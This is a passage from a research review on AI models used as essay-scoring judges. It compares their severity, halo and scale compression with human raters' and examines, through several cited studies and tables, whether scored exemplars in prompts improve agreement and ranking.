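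*How Does Frame-of-Reference Training Increase Rater Accuracy?* (Baret, 2018) found signs that the training works by improving how raters reason about people's characteristics, not by raising their motivation or confidence. This gives some reason to expect that the effect might carry over to a model, which there would not be if training worked mainly by making people try harder. The experiment had only 32 students, so it cannot settle the question.

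The experiment on practice and feedback suggests that exemplars may not be enough to convey the standard, because teaching the standard without practice did not improve accuracy. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who rate search dogs, likewise found that a written list of benchmarks was not enough for at least some raters, and suggests that they might need to see examples and discuss the differences between levels.

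Davis's results are more encouraging. The most accurate raters generally went back to the exemplars more often than the least accurate ones. But they also took longer to decide, so their accuracy may have come from using the exemplars or from being more careful in general.

People keep some of what they learn in training. Gorman cites studies in which trained raters were still more accurate than untrained ones after 48 hours, and in which accuracy had not significantly declined after two weeks. A prompted model keeps nothing between calls, because scoring essays doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer has to supply the exemplars again with every essay, so they work more like a reference sheet that a rater rereads each time than like a training course.

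Practice is the part of training with the clearest effect on human accuracy, but it is also the hardest to copy, and a prompt full of scored examples leaves it out. A human trainee commits to a score, learns the correct one and adjusts. After a model scores a practice set, nothing changes unless someone uses the results to add corrected examples to the prompt, rewrite the instructions or train the weights on the correct scores. A developer who rewrites the instructions has to work out what the errors have in common, which human trainees do for themselves.

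A model also does not tire, so it doesn't need the breaks and small batches that help people concentrate. That removes one source of inconsistency, but it also weakens the comparison with people, since much of the benefit of human training comes from reducing inconsistency. Human raters each have their own standards, which training can draw together. Repeated calls to one model differ much less, because they share the same weights and usually the same prompt. Their scores may still vary a little, since models usually generate text partly at random, but a severe judge is likely to be severe in nearly every call, so averaging the calls will not remove the error.

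Severity is also the fault that training removes least reliably in people. It can be large in models too, since judges' average scores differed widely in Sunkavalli's study. A prompt might change a model's severity more easily than training changes a person's, but the human studies give no particular reason to expect this.

Scored examples can bring a model's scores closer to human scores without teaching it what the scores mean. If most of the examples in a prompt have a 3, the model may give more 3s because it is continuing the pattern. If all the high-scoring examples are long, it may reward length. People can also learn to reward length, which is why testing organizations vary their examples, but human raters can discuss their reasons and a trainer can correct bad ones. Thampy and colleagues note that research on clinical examiners has not settled whether calibration should aim for matching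 scores, shared reasoning or both. The difference matters for an AI judge because one that matches human scores by rewarding length will score a long, poor answer too high.

One way to tell the two apart is to give the judge the same exemplars with the scores shuffled. If its agreement with human raters improves just as much, the correct scores did not cause the improvement. Another is to test the judge on short, strong responses and long, weak ones, where scoring by length and scoring by the standard give different results.

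The research on error training is also relevant to writing prompts. Instructions such as "do not be lenient" or "use the full range of scores" are like warning a rater about errors. They specify how scores should be distributed but not which responses deserve which scores. A judge told to use the full range may spread out its scores even when the essays are similar in quality. Descriptions and examples of each level do give the judge guidance on this, but whether they improve a model's scores has to be measured on models.

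## How AI judges score before they are anchored

When the prompt contains a rubric but no scored examples, most AI judges in recent studies score essays lower than human raters do. The judges differ much more in how high they score than in how well they rank the essays. Some also score weak work too high and strong work too low. Anchoring has to correct all of these faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

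### Separating severity from quality

A rater's average can be low because the rater is severe or because the essays were weak. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989, separates the two. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* gives this formula:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater j gives person n a score of k on task i, and Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the probability of a score of k − 1. Bₙ is the person's ability, or the quality of the text if the researcher models texts instead of writers. Dᵢ is the difficulty of the task or criterion, and Cⱼ is the severity of the rater. Fₖ is the difficulty of getting a score of k rather than k − 1. Bₙ, Dᵢ, Cⱼ and Fₖ are all measured in logits, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

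Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. The odds of a 4 against a 3 are then 1, and their logarithm is 0. For a rater with a severity of 1, the logarithm falls to −1 and the odds to 0.37, so this rater is much more likely to give the same essay a 3 than a 4.

Software estimates all these values together from the observed scores. It can tell a severe rater from one who received weak essays only if the raters' work overlaps. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes describes a typical arrangement from a German language test. Two raters scored each of 307 essays, and one extra rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' workloads, which linked all 18.

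Two of these trained raters, numbers 13 and 03, scored the same 21 essays on a four-level scale. Their scores correlated at 0.66, but rater 03 never scored an essay lower than rater 13 did and averaged about one level higher. According to Winsteps, Edgeworth found such differences in severity in 1890, when he reported that examiners' leniency varied about half as much as candidates' ability.

The basic Rasch model gives each rater a single severity. It also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out. If a judge is lenient with weak essays and severe with strong ones, a single severity value will hide that pattern, so researchers check how far the judge's actual scores depart from the scores the model predicts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for summaries, with separate Rasch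 models for human and AI raters.

### Twelve judges scoring the same essays

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English school essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model scored every essay three times from a rubric, with an answer limit too short for written reasoning before the score.

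ENEM essays receive up to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40. Eleven of the twelve AI judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters. The table shows six of the judges, including the most lenient and the most severe.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
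| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with human scores, but their average scores are 149 points apart. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation, yet its scores average 147 points below the human ones. The gap between the most lenient and most severe judges is 219 points, or 44 points per criterion, which is more than one step of the scale.

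The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays. Each essay has one score from an unknown rater. Claude Sonnet 4.6's severity of 189 points is therefore measured against those websites' standard, which may differ from the official examiners'. The 219-point gap between judges does not depend on the human scores.

ASAP offers a better human comparison because two trained raters scored each essay independently. On the four sets of essays that Sunkavalli used, the averages of the first and second human scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages tend to span a wider range than two, even if judges vary no more than people do, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'.

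Even the fairer figure probably exaggerates the difference. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) notes that the same two people are unlikely to have scored every essay in a collection as large as ASAP, though its documentation does not say. If "rater 1" is many people, their differences in severity average out, and the two sets of scores look alike even when individual raters are far apart. The German raters 13 and 03 differed by about 35% of their scale's range, slightly more than the widest gap between AI judges on ASAP. Both gaps come from extreme pairs, since the two German raters were unusually mismatched and the AI gap is between the most lenient and most severe of eleven judges.

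Because every judge scored every ENEM essay, Sunkavalli could also divide the variation in total scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences in judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
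| Judges' different treatment of topics | 1.0% |

The standard deviation is about 64 points for judges' severity and 117 points for essays on the same topic. The ratio is just over half, close to what Edgeworth found among examiners in 1890. The ratio depends partly on the sample, since Sunkavalli chose essays from across the range of human scores. Still, it suggests that differences in severity among unanchored AI judges are about as large as those that led testing organizations to standardize their raters.

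### Repeated calls and accuracy

Averaging three calls cuts the variation between calls to a third but leaves the judge's severity and its disagreements about particular essays unchanged. Most judges were consistent enough without the extra calls. Sunkavalli measured self-consistency as the variation between essays divided by the sum of that variation and the variation between calls. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. Much of the inconsistency came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge, but changed no judge's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

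The judges were consistent but not accurate. On three of the four ASAP sets, even the best judge's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two human scores. On set 7, for example, the best judge was typically off by 3.54 points on a scale with a 12-point range, while the two human scores typically differed by 1.88. On set 8, the best judge's error was slightly smaller than the human difference, at 2.63 points against 2.74.

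Averaging different judges' scores can cancel some of their differences in severity, but not an error they share. All eleven judges scored below the human average on all four ASAP sets, so a panel of all eleven would still have scored too low, by about 19% of the score range on average.

### Halo

To measure halo, Sunkavalli subtracted the score the Rasch model predicted for each criterion from the score the judge gave. If the remainders for different criteria tend to rise and fall together, a single general impression may be influencing them all. The remainders correlated at 0.26 on average for the judges on the ENEM essays, compared with 0.15 for human raters on two ASAP sets. The difference just exceeded the margin of 0.10 set in advance, which suggested that the judges had more halo than people.

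However, the judges and the humans had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the two ASAP sets on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one Rasch model to everyone's scores on each set. This reversed the result, with the judges typically showing less halo than the humans. The judges' median was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the higher of the two human values on either set.

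The second comparison is fairer, but it doesn't settle whether judges show more halo than people either, because the same human scores gave values between 0 and 0.26 in a model fitted to humans alone and between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. In a separate test of six cheaper judges, asking for each criterion's score in its own call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16.

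### Why studies disagree about severity

*Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) compared ten models with two certified human raters on 120 Chinese texts by 30 American college students, scored from 0 to 6. An earlier version, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025), gives the detailed results. For overall scores, severity ranged from −0.81 logits for the second human rater, the most lenient, to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, the most severe. The odds of a text receiving the higher of two adjacent scores were therefore about eight times as high with that human rater as with Gemini 2.0.

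The prompts in this study included sample texts for every score level, so the judges already had anchors. Their average scores still spanned about 18% of the score range, compared with a 7% gap between the two humans. The study covered only 30 students, which Jiao and colleagues acknowledge is too few to rank the models. On each task, at least one model agreed with one of the humans more closely than the humans agreed with each other, but that is the best of 20 comparisons on 30 texts and could be due to chance alone.

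The study also shows that whether an AI judge seems lenient or severe can depend on which human rater it is compared with. GPT-3.5's average score of 3.62 was lenient compared with one rater's 3.49 and severe compared with the other's 3.93.

Giving a judge a detailed rubric can change how severely it scores the same essays, but does not reliably bring its scores closer to those of human raters. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five models either a bare scale or the full rubric, without scored examples. On ASAP 2.0, a collection of essays scored from 1 to 6, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.39 points below the human scores with the bare scale and 0.05 below with the rubric. On ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners, the same model averaged 0.66 points below the human scores with the bare scale and 0.83 below with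 the rubric.

Sunkavalli also found that asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, in different directions for different judges. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the judges' order of severity, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. A severity offset measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

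Scores also depend on the model. With the same full rubric on ASAP 2.0, GPT-OSS 20B averaged 1.11 points below the human scores, a much larger gap than Llama 3.1 70B's. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of GPT and Llama models and found that newer generations did not steadily get closer to human scores. Sunkavalli also found that replacing a model with a newer version could make scoring harsher or more lenient.

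Mathew and colleagues used ASAP sets 1 and 7 and DREsS, a collection of essays by university students learning English. The two human raters on ASAP had a QWK of 0.72 with each other, while no model exceeded 0.30 with either of them. Differences in the level and spread of scores explain part of this gap. On set 1, for instance, Llama 3 had a QWK of 0.30 with the first rater but a correlation of 0.57.

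The researchers then read the essays that people and models disagreed on most. Models often gave higher scores than people did to short essays that addressed the question but barely developed an answer. They gave lower scores than people did to some well-developed essays with small language errors. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay that human raters had given full marks. This fits the idea that people forgive small slips in a good essay, but Mathew and colleagues say they cannot test this with the available data.

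Scores for separate criteria support part of this account. When the prompt gave only the names of the criteria, Llama 3.1 70B scored ELLIPSE essays 0.12 points too low on cohesion and 1.04 points too low on grammar. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances for learners, whereas the prompt did not tell the model who had written the essays. Mathew and colleagues tried stating the student's grade level, which brought small improvements in only some cases.

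An AI judge's scores can track essay length less closely than human scores do, or more closely. On ASAP 2.0, length correlated with human scores at 0.71 and with Llama 3.1 70B's scores at 0.47. On ELLIPSE, the correlations were 0.18 for humans and 0.33 for the model. Kucia and colleagues interpret the ASAP 2.0 result as the model following the rubric more strictly. It could equally mean that the model gives too little credit for ideas that take more words to develop, which would match what Mathew and colleagues saw in short essays.

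### A constant offset or a compressed scale

Suppose a judge compresses the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. It gives 350 to an essay that deserves 300 and 750 to one that deserves 900, so its average error is −50 points. Adding 50 to every score would remove that average error but would raise the weak essay to 400, further from the right score.

Mathew and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped essays by human score, and so did Sunkavalli. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth.

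Grouping by a human score makes even a perfect judge appear to compress the scale. Human scores contain error, and the lowest-scored group includes more than its share of essays that raters happened to score too low. The true quality of that group is therefore closer to the average than its scores suggest. This effect is called regression to the mean. If human scores have reliability R and the relationship is roughly a straight line:

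expected true quality = average + R × (human score − average)

The two human raters' scores on the ASAP sets that Mathew and colleagues used correlated at 0.72, so R is about 0.72 for one rater. The true quality of essays that this rater scored 2 points below average is therefore 1.44 points below average. A judge that scored true quality exactly would appear 0.56 points too lenient with these essays, and 0.56 points too severe with essays that the rater scored 2 points above average.

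Sunkavalli avoided this problem on ASAP by grouping essays by the first human score and comparing the judges with the second. If the first rater scored an essay too low by chance, the second rater was no more likely than usual to do the same. All eleven judges still showed compression on sets 1 and 7. There was none on set 2, and the pattern reversed on set 8.

Mathew and colleagues also used sets 1 and 7. They compared the models with the same rater whose scores defined the groups, so their figures overstate the compression, but some of it is probably real. DREsS has only one human score per essay, so the same check isn't possible there. The ENEM figures have this problem too, and Sunkavalli treats them as upper limits.

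Comparing standard deviations avoids the grouping, but error also widens the spread of human scores. A judge that measured true quality perfectly would have a standard deviation only √R times the human one, where R is the reliability of the human scores. In Kucia and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 70B's standard deviation with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0 was 0.90 times the human one, which error in the human scores alone could explain. For grammar on ELLIPSE, it was 0.54 times the human one. Error could explain that only if R were about 0.29, so the judge's scores were probably too close together.

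In the ten-model study, by contrast, nine models spread their overall scores more widely than either human rater did. The sample texts for every score level may have encouraged the models to use more of the scale, but the study did not test the models without these texts.

A judge can also appear to compress the scale because it ranks essays poorly. If its scores vary as widely as human scores but correlate with them at only 0.5, the judge's score rises by an average of half a point for each 1-point rise in the human score. Doubling each judge score's distance from the mean would correct the average scores for weak and strong essays but also double the judge's random errors on individual essays.

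## What scored examples in the prompt do to agreement

The simplest way to try to correct a judge's level, spread and ranking is to show it responses that people have already scored, much as human raters are given an anchor set. Researchers call this few-shot prompting (a prompt without examples is zero-shot). In most studies of essay scoring, the examples bring the judge's scores closer to human scores, sometimes by a lot. Fewer studies show whether the judge also gets better at telling good essays from bad ones.

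### How exemplars enter the prompt

A typical prompt contains instructions, a rubric, several scored examples and finally the essay to be scored. Yeadon and colleagues used a physics essay prompt with five student responses, each with its average mark from human markers. The prompt instructs the model to use these responses only to see what low, middling and high marks look like, and not to copy their phrases. The question, the mark scheme and the new essay follow, and the model returns a whole-number mark out of 20.

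Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, tried several ways of showing the model scored texts. In one, the model always sees the same best, average and worst texts. In another, a search program picks the scored texts most similar to the new one. In a third, the model grades scored texts one at a time, seeing the correct grade after each, and then grades the new text. This third method comes closest to the practice with feedback that human raters get.

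If the judge is meant to match human raters, people have to score the examples. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the prompt includes the score that the judge itself gave a reference example. This may make the judge more consistent across answers, but it gives the judge no information about a human scale.

A model could learn from human-scored examples where the middle of the scale lies and how widely scores usually vary around it. It could also learn which features of a response earn a higher score, which is the main reason for showing examples to human raters. Or it could learn only which scores are common and repeat them. Any of these can reduce the average error, but only learning the right features helps the model rank responses correctly.

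### Studies that report large gains

*Anchor Is the Key* used argumentative essays by secondary school students to test prompts with rubrics, source materials and anchor papers. The anchor papers significantly improved the models' agreement with human raters and brought it closer to the agreement between two humans. GPT-4o did best, but the much cheaper GPT-4o mini came close.

Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, compared two designs for having GPT-5.1 score 450 essays from ASAP 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the single-agent design, one call produces the score. In the multi-agent design, three calls score content, structure and language separately, and a fourth combines the results according to rules. For example, if any of the three scores is a 1, the final score must be a 1. They tested both designs with the rubric alone and with the rubric plus 12 exemplars, two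 for each score level.

| | QWK without exemplars | QWK with exemplars | Exact matches without | Exact matches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 0.57 | 0.72 | 49% | 54% |
| Multi-agent | 0.59 | 0.75 | 48% | 57% |

Exemplars raised QWK by about 0.15 in both designs, while the three extra calls added only about 0.03.

The single-agent judge improved only on the better essays. Of the 132 essays that people had scored 4 or higher, it matched the human score on 46 without exemplars and 72 with them. On the 318 essays that people had scored 3 or lower, its exact matches fell from 175 to 171. Even with exemplars, it gave a 5 to only 8 of the 26 essays that people had scored 5, and it often gave the best essays a 3 or a 4.

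Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, used 541 essays about national parks or crabs by American third and fourth graders. Professional raters had scored each essay on six traits from 1 to 5, for totals from 6 to 30. The basic prompt contained the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step. The fullest prompt also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knew how children of this age write, and gave it five scored essays.

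| Model | QWK with the basic prompt | QWK with the fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

These gains cannot all be attributed to the scored essays, because the fullest prompt also added the role. The models still agreed with the first human rater less closely than Project Essay Grade did (0.76), and much less closely than a second human rater did (0.91, based on only 57 essays).

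The fullest prompt also worked less well for children still learning English. GPT-4o's QWK was 0.67 for them and 0.74 for native or fluent speakers, and the other two models had slightly wider gaps. The models may not be the only cause, because a narrower range of scores among the language learners would also lower their QWK.

### Separating scale from quality

When agreement rises after anchoring, the judge may have learned to tell good essays from bad, or only where scores usually lie. QWK mixes the two, but the formula for it in terms of means and variances can be split into two factors:

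QWK = r × C, with C = 2 × SDₕ × SDⱼ / (SDₕ² + SDⱼ² + (human mean − judge mean)²)

r is the Pearson correlation between the human and judge scores, and SDₕ and SDⱼ are their standard deviations. C depends only on the level and spread of the scores. It equals 1 when the judge's mean and standard deviation match the human ones, and is smaller otherwise. Judge A in the first section, whose only fault was severity, has an r of 1 and a C of 0.5. A judge raises C by learning the scale and r by learning to recognize quality.

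Since C cannot exceed 1, QWK cannot exceed a positive r. The single-agent judge's QWK with exemplars was 0.72, so its correlation with human scores was at least 0.72. Its correlation without exemplars is missing, but suppose it was also 0.72. Its QWK would then be 0.57 if its scores had the right spread but averaged 0.75 points too low, or if they had the right average but varied only half as much as the human scores. Errors of this size are common without exemplars, and Kucia and colleagues found a larger one on essays from the same collection.

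GPT-5.1 may have learned nothing about good writing from the exemplars, or it may have learned a great deal. Idowu and Almasoud report only QWK and exact matches, which are not enough to tell.

The same uncertainty applies to Claude Sonnet 4's rise in QWK from 0.30 to 0.69, the largest in Huang and Wilson's study. In Sunkavalli's study of unanchored judges, the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.53 but a QWK of only 0.25, so C was about 0.47. With the same C, a correlation of 0.69 would give a QWK of about 0.32. A closer match to the human scale could therefore explain almost all of Claude Sonnet 4's gain on its own.

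The most direct way to check whether exemplars help a judge rank essays is to score the same essays with and without them and compare the rank correlations with human scores. If the error falls but the rank correlation doesn't improve, the exemplars have done no more than a score conversion, which adjusts the judge's scores afterwards with a formula. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 conversion methods significantly reduced judges' errors, but the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494.

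When a sample mixes different groups, rank correlation can rise even if the model gets no better at ranking items within each group. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models predicted how well reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones. Giving GPT-5.5 four examples raised its overall rank correlation with the true values from 0.13 to 0.26, but among questions for language learners at the same level, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The examples had mainly taught the model the range of values and how they differ between levels.

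An essay judge could similarly learn that essays on one topic tend to score higher than essays on another. The ASAP 2.0 collection covers seven topics, and Huang and Wilson combined essays from two school grades that wrote on different topics. In both cases, a convincing test would compare the judge's ranking of essays with the human ranking within each topic.

### Better ranking in one study

Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, report QWK and rank correlation for each grade. They had one model score 1,500 student narratives, 500 each from grades 6, 7 and 8, on a scale of 0 to 4. They tested exemplars in an ordinary prompt and in one built by evidence-centered design. In this method, the test designer first sets out what the test should measure, which features of a response count as evidence and what kind of task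 will bring them out. The table shows each measure without and then with exemplars.

| Grade | Ordinary prompt: QWK | Ordinary prompt: rank correlation | Evidence-centered prompt: QWK | Evidence-centered prompt: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.626 → 0.700 | 0.744 → 0.759 | 0.679 → 0.814 | 0.769 → 0.832 |
| 7 | 0.635 → 0.691 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.727 → 0.845 | 0.769 → 0.859 |
| 8 | 0.639 → 0.710 | 0.716 → 0.762 | 0.706 → 0.886 | 0.748 → 0.889 |

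In the ordinary prompt, exemplars mainly improved the judge's use of the scale. On average, QWK rose by 0.067 and the rank correlation by only 0.027, and the small gains in rank correlation in grades 6 and 7 could be due to chance. If we use the rank correlation as r in the formula above, better ordering accounts for roughly a third of the proportional gain in QWK.

It accounts for about two-thirds in the evidence-centered prompt. The rank correlation rose by 0.098 on average, the best evidence among these studies that exemplars can help a judge recognize quality.

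Part of that rise may still come from how the model uses the scale. The model overused the score of 2 in every version of the prompt, and those essays tie in the ranking even if the model could distinguish them. Exemplars that encourage a model to use more of the scale break some of these ties, which can raise the rank correlation even if the model is no better at judging the essays. Asking the model which of two essays is better, with and without exemplars, would largely avoid this problem.

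It is not clear why exemplars helped more in the evidence-centered prompt. A model may learn more from an exemplar when the prompt explains which features matter, just as California's trainee raters study exemplars annotated with the reasons for their scores. But Xiong and colleagues also say the method gave them better criteria for choosing exemplars, so the exemplars themselves may have been more useful.

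### Better marks without better ranking

In the Durham physics study, exemplars brought the judges' marks much closer to human marks but left their ranking of the scripts as poor as before. Yeadon and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words each, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics, and received a total mark out of 100. Five human markers also marked every script. The exemplars were five other scripts, with human marks ranging from near the bottom to near the top.

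The last two columns compare the average of the five models' marks with the average of the five human marks.

| | Mean mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | | |
| Models without guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.42 | 0.09 |
| Models with the mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.86 | −0.04 |
| Models with the mark scheme and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.16 | 0.03 |

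The mark scheme, which lists course content and ideas an essay might include, hardly changed the models' severity. Adding exemplars removed most of that severity and cut the average error by three-quarters. But the rank correlation stayed close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.28. QWK was 0.07, because matching the scale barely raises QWK when the correlation is near zero.

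A judge could achieve such a low error without being able to tell the scripts apart. The five markers barely agree, so averaging their marks cancels most of the variation. Given the study's estimate of 0.035 for one marker's reliability, the standard deviation falls from 6.1 for single marks to about 2.9 for the averages. If the averages follow a bell curve, a judge that gave every script 64 would differ from them by about 3.0 marks on average, slightly better than the 3.16 the five models achieved together.

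The exemplars also contained little information about quality. In the prompt template, their marks run only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, so a model that stayed within this range and gave whole marks could use only 13 and 14. Most of this two-mark range is noise, because the average of five such markers has a reliability of about 0.15. The expected difference in true quality between the lowest and highest exemplars is therefore only 0.15 × 2, or 0.3 marks. The models had to learn what makes an essay good from five examples that were probably almost equally good, at least by any standard that the markers shared.

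For the same reason, the study cannot show that exemplars fail to teach quality. Even a judge that scored every script at its true quality would correlate with the human averages at only about 0.39, the square root of 0.15. Because the markers' reliability is uncertain, this ceiling could be anywhere between zero and about 0.6. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked the scripts in much the same order each time it marked them without exemplars, with correlations between runs of at least 0.82. It was clearly responding to something in the essays, but the human marks are too noisy to tell whether that was quality.

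Yeadon and colleagues accept that the result does not make language models inherently poor judges of essays. They also suggest that exemplars may undermine a judge's ability to distinguish better essays from worse ones, but their data do not establish this, because the rank correlation changed by much less than its margin of error. The safer interpretation is that the models used the exemplars to work out where marks usually lie, much as they deferred to false model solutions in the study's physics tests.

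Anyone anchoring a judge should first check whether the human raters agree on which responses are better. If they don't, scored examples cannot convey a shared standard, and a fall in the judge's error will almost certainly look more impressive than it is.

### Weak results on Austrian exams

Exemplars sometimes fail to correct even the scale. The ten judges that Jiao and colleagues tested differed widely in severity even with sample texts in the prompt. Kubesch and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested four freely downloadable models on German essays from Austria's school-leaving exam, which is graded from 1 (the best) to 5 (a fail). One of the models, Mixtral 8x7B, gave almost every text a 3, even when the prompt included a best, an average and a worst text.

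The researchers ran most of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B because it was the only model that gave reasonably varied grades in a reliable format. It graded 101 exams of two texts each, scoring each text on four criteria. The table shows its agreement with the human examiner on the final grade.

| How the model saw the exemplars | QWK | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 0.29 | 20.8% |
| Best, average and worst texts in the prompt | 0.46 | 28.0% |
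| Best, average and worst texts, with the correct grade after each attempt | 0.40 | 25.7% |
| Three or five texts, depending on the task, with the correct grade after each attempt | 0.43 | 24.8% |

All three arrangements raised agreement, but from a very low starting point. The best result in the table has exact matches on only about seven more exams than the result without exemplars. Most results come from a single run, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The models also treated errors introduced by scanning the printed exams as the students' own mistakes.

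Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well as practice on exemplars gave the highest exact-match rate, 32.8%, but a QWK of only 0.23. The published percentages for this version are consistent with a total of 58 exams, so the model probably did not produce usable grades for the rest.

When Llama first graded exemplars and saw the correct answers, it used the full range of grades, including the top grade, which it never awarded without this practice. Its QWK for the structure of the longer text also rose from 0.09 to about 0.5. Kubesch and colleagues warn that the lower average errors from placing exemplars directly in the prompt mean less than they seem to, because the grades varied so little. Judge C in the first section had a low error for the same reason.

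These results do not show how much Llama learned about quality. Only one person graded each exam, so there is no way to estimate how closely even a perfect judge could have matched the grades. The order of the examples alone could also change an essay's grade, which suggests that the model was partly following the numbers it had just seen. When the practice exemplars ran from best to worst, its later grades tended to be too low, and when Kubesch and colleagues reversed the order, they tended to be too high.

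## How many examples, which ones, and when to train on scores instead

An AI judge can score about as well with three examples as with a dozen or more, and the mix of scores among the examples can matter more than their number. When people have already scored a thousand or more responses to the same question, training a model on those scores has so far worked better than showing it examples.

### Number of examples

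Early tests gave little reason to use long sets of examples. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Chamieh and colleagues in which GPT models scored short answers no better, and in many cases worse, when the prompt contained more examples. A newer comparison also found little benefit, though its models date from 2024 as well.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score essays from three ASAP tasks. They compared the 10 to 18 scored examples in the original instructions for human raters with a set of three: one high, one medium and one low.

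They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of essay pairs that the judge and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.437 means that the judge and the raters agree on the order of about 72% of pairs.

| Essay task | Do the examples include reasons? | GPT-4o: 10–18 examples → 3 | Llama: 10–18 examples → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
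| Task 1 | Yes | 0.437 → 0.387 | 0.576 → 0.571 |
| Task 4 | Yes | 0.695 → 0.687 | 0.700 → 0.699 |
| Task 6 | No | 0.629 → 0.644 | 0.666 → 0.680 |

All three changes for GPT-4o and Llama's change on task 6 are statistically significant but small. The largest affects the order of only two or three pairs in a hundred. The longer sets may still have helped the judges match the level and spread of human scores, which tau does not measure.

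Going from no examples to a few made more difference, at least for GPT-4o. In a second test, Huynh and colleagues had the judges score criteria such as organization and word choice in separate calls, first without examples and then with three examples and some further context. GPT-4o's agreement rose significantly on all 13 combinations of task and criterion, for instance from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice on task 1. Llama's rose significantly on two and fell significantly on three. The test cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the context.

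GPT-4o's gains probably reflect better ranking and not just fewer ties, which could have explained part of the improvement that Xiong and colleagues found. The researchers calculated each of GPT-4o's scores as an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and such averages rarely tie. For example, if the model gives a 3 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 40%, the essay gets 3.4.

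The same researchers tested judges that rated how well AI answers follow instructions. Three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither rise was statistically significant. When the judges had to answer a list of yes/no questions about each response, asking each question in a separate call had a much larger effect, raising GPT-4o's tau from 0.167 to 0.464 and Llama's from 0.166 to 0.445. The judges said "yes" too readily when they were asked everything at once. On essays, separate calls helped Llama on 11 of the 13 combinations, but they helped GPT-4o on only six and made it worse on four.

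### The mix of scores

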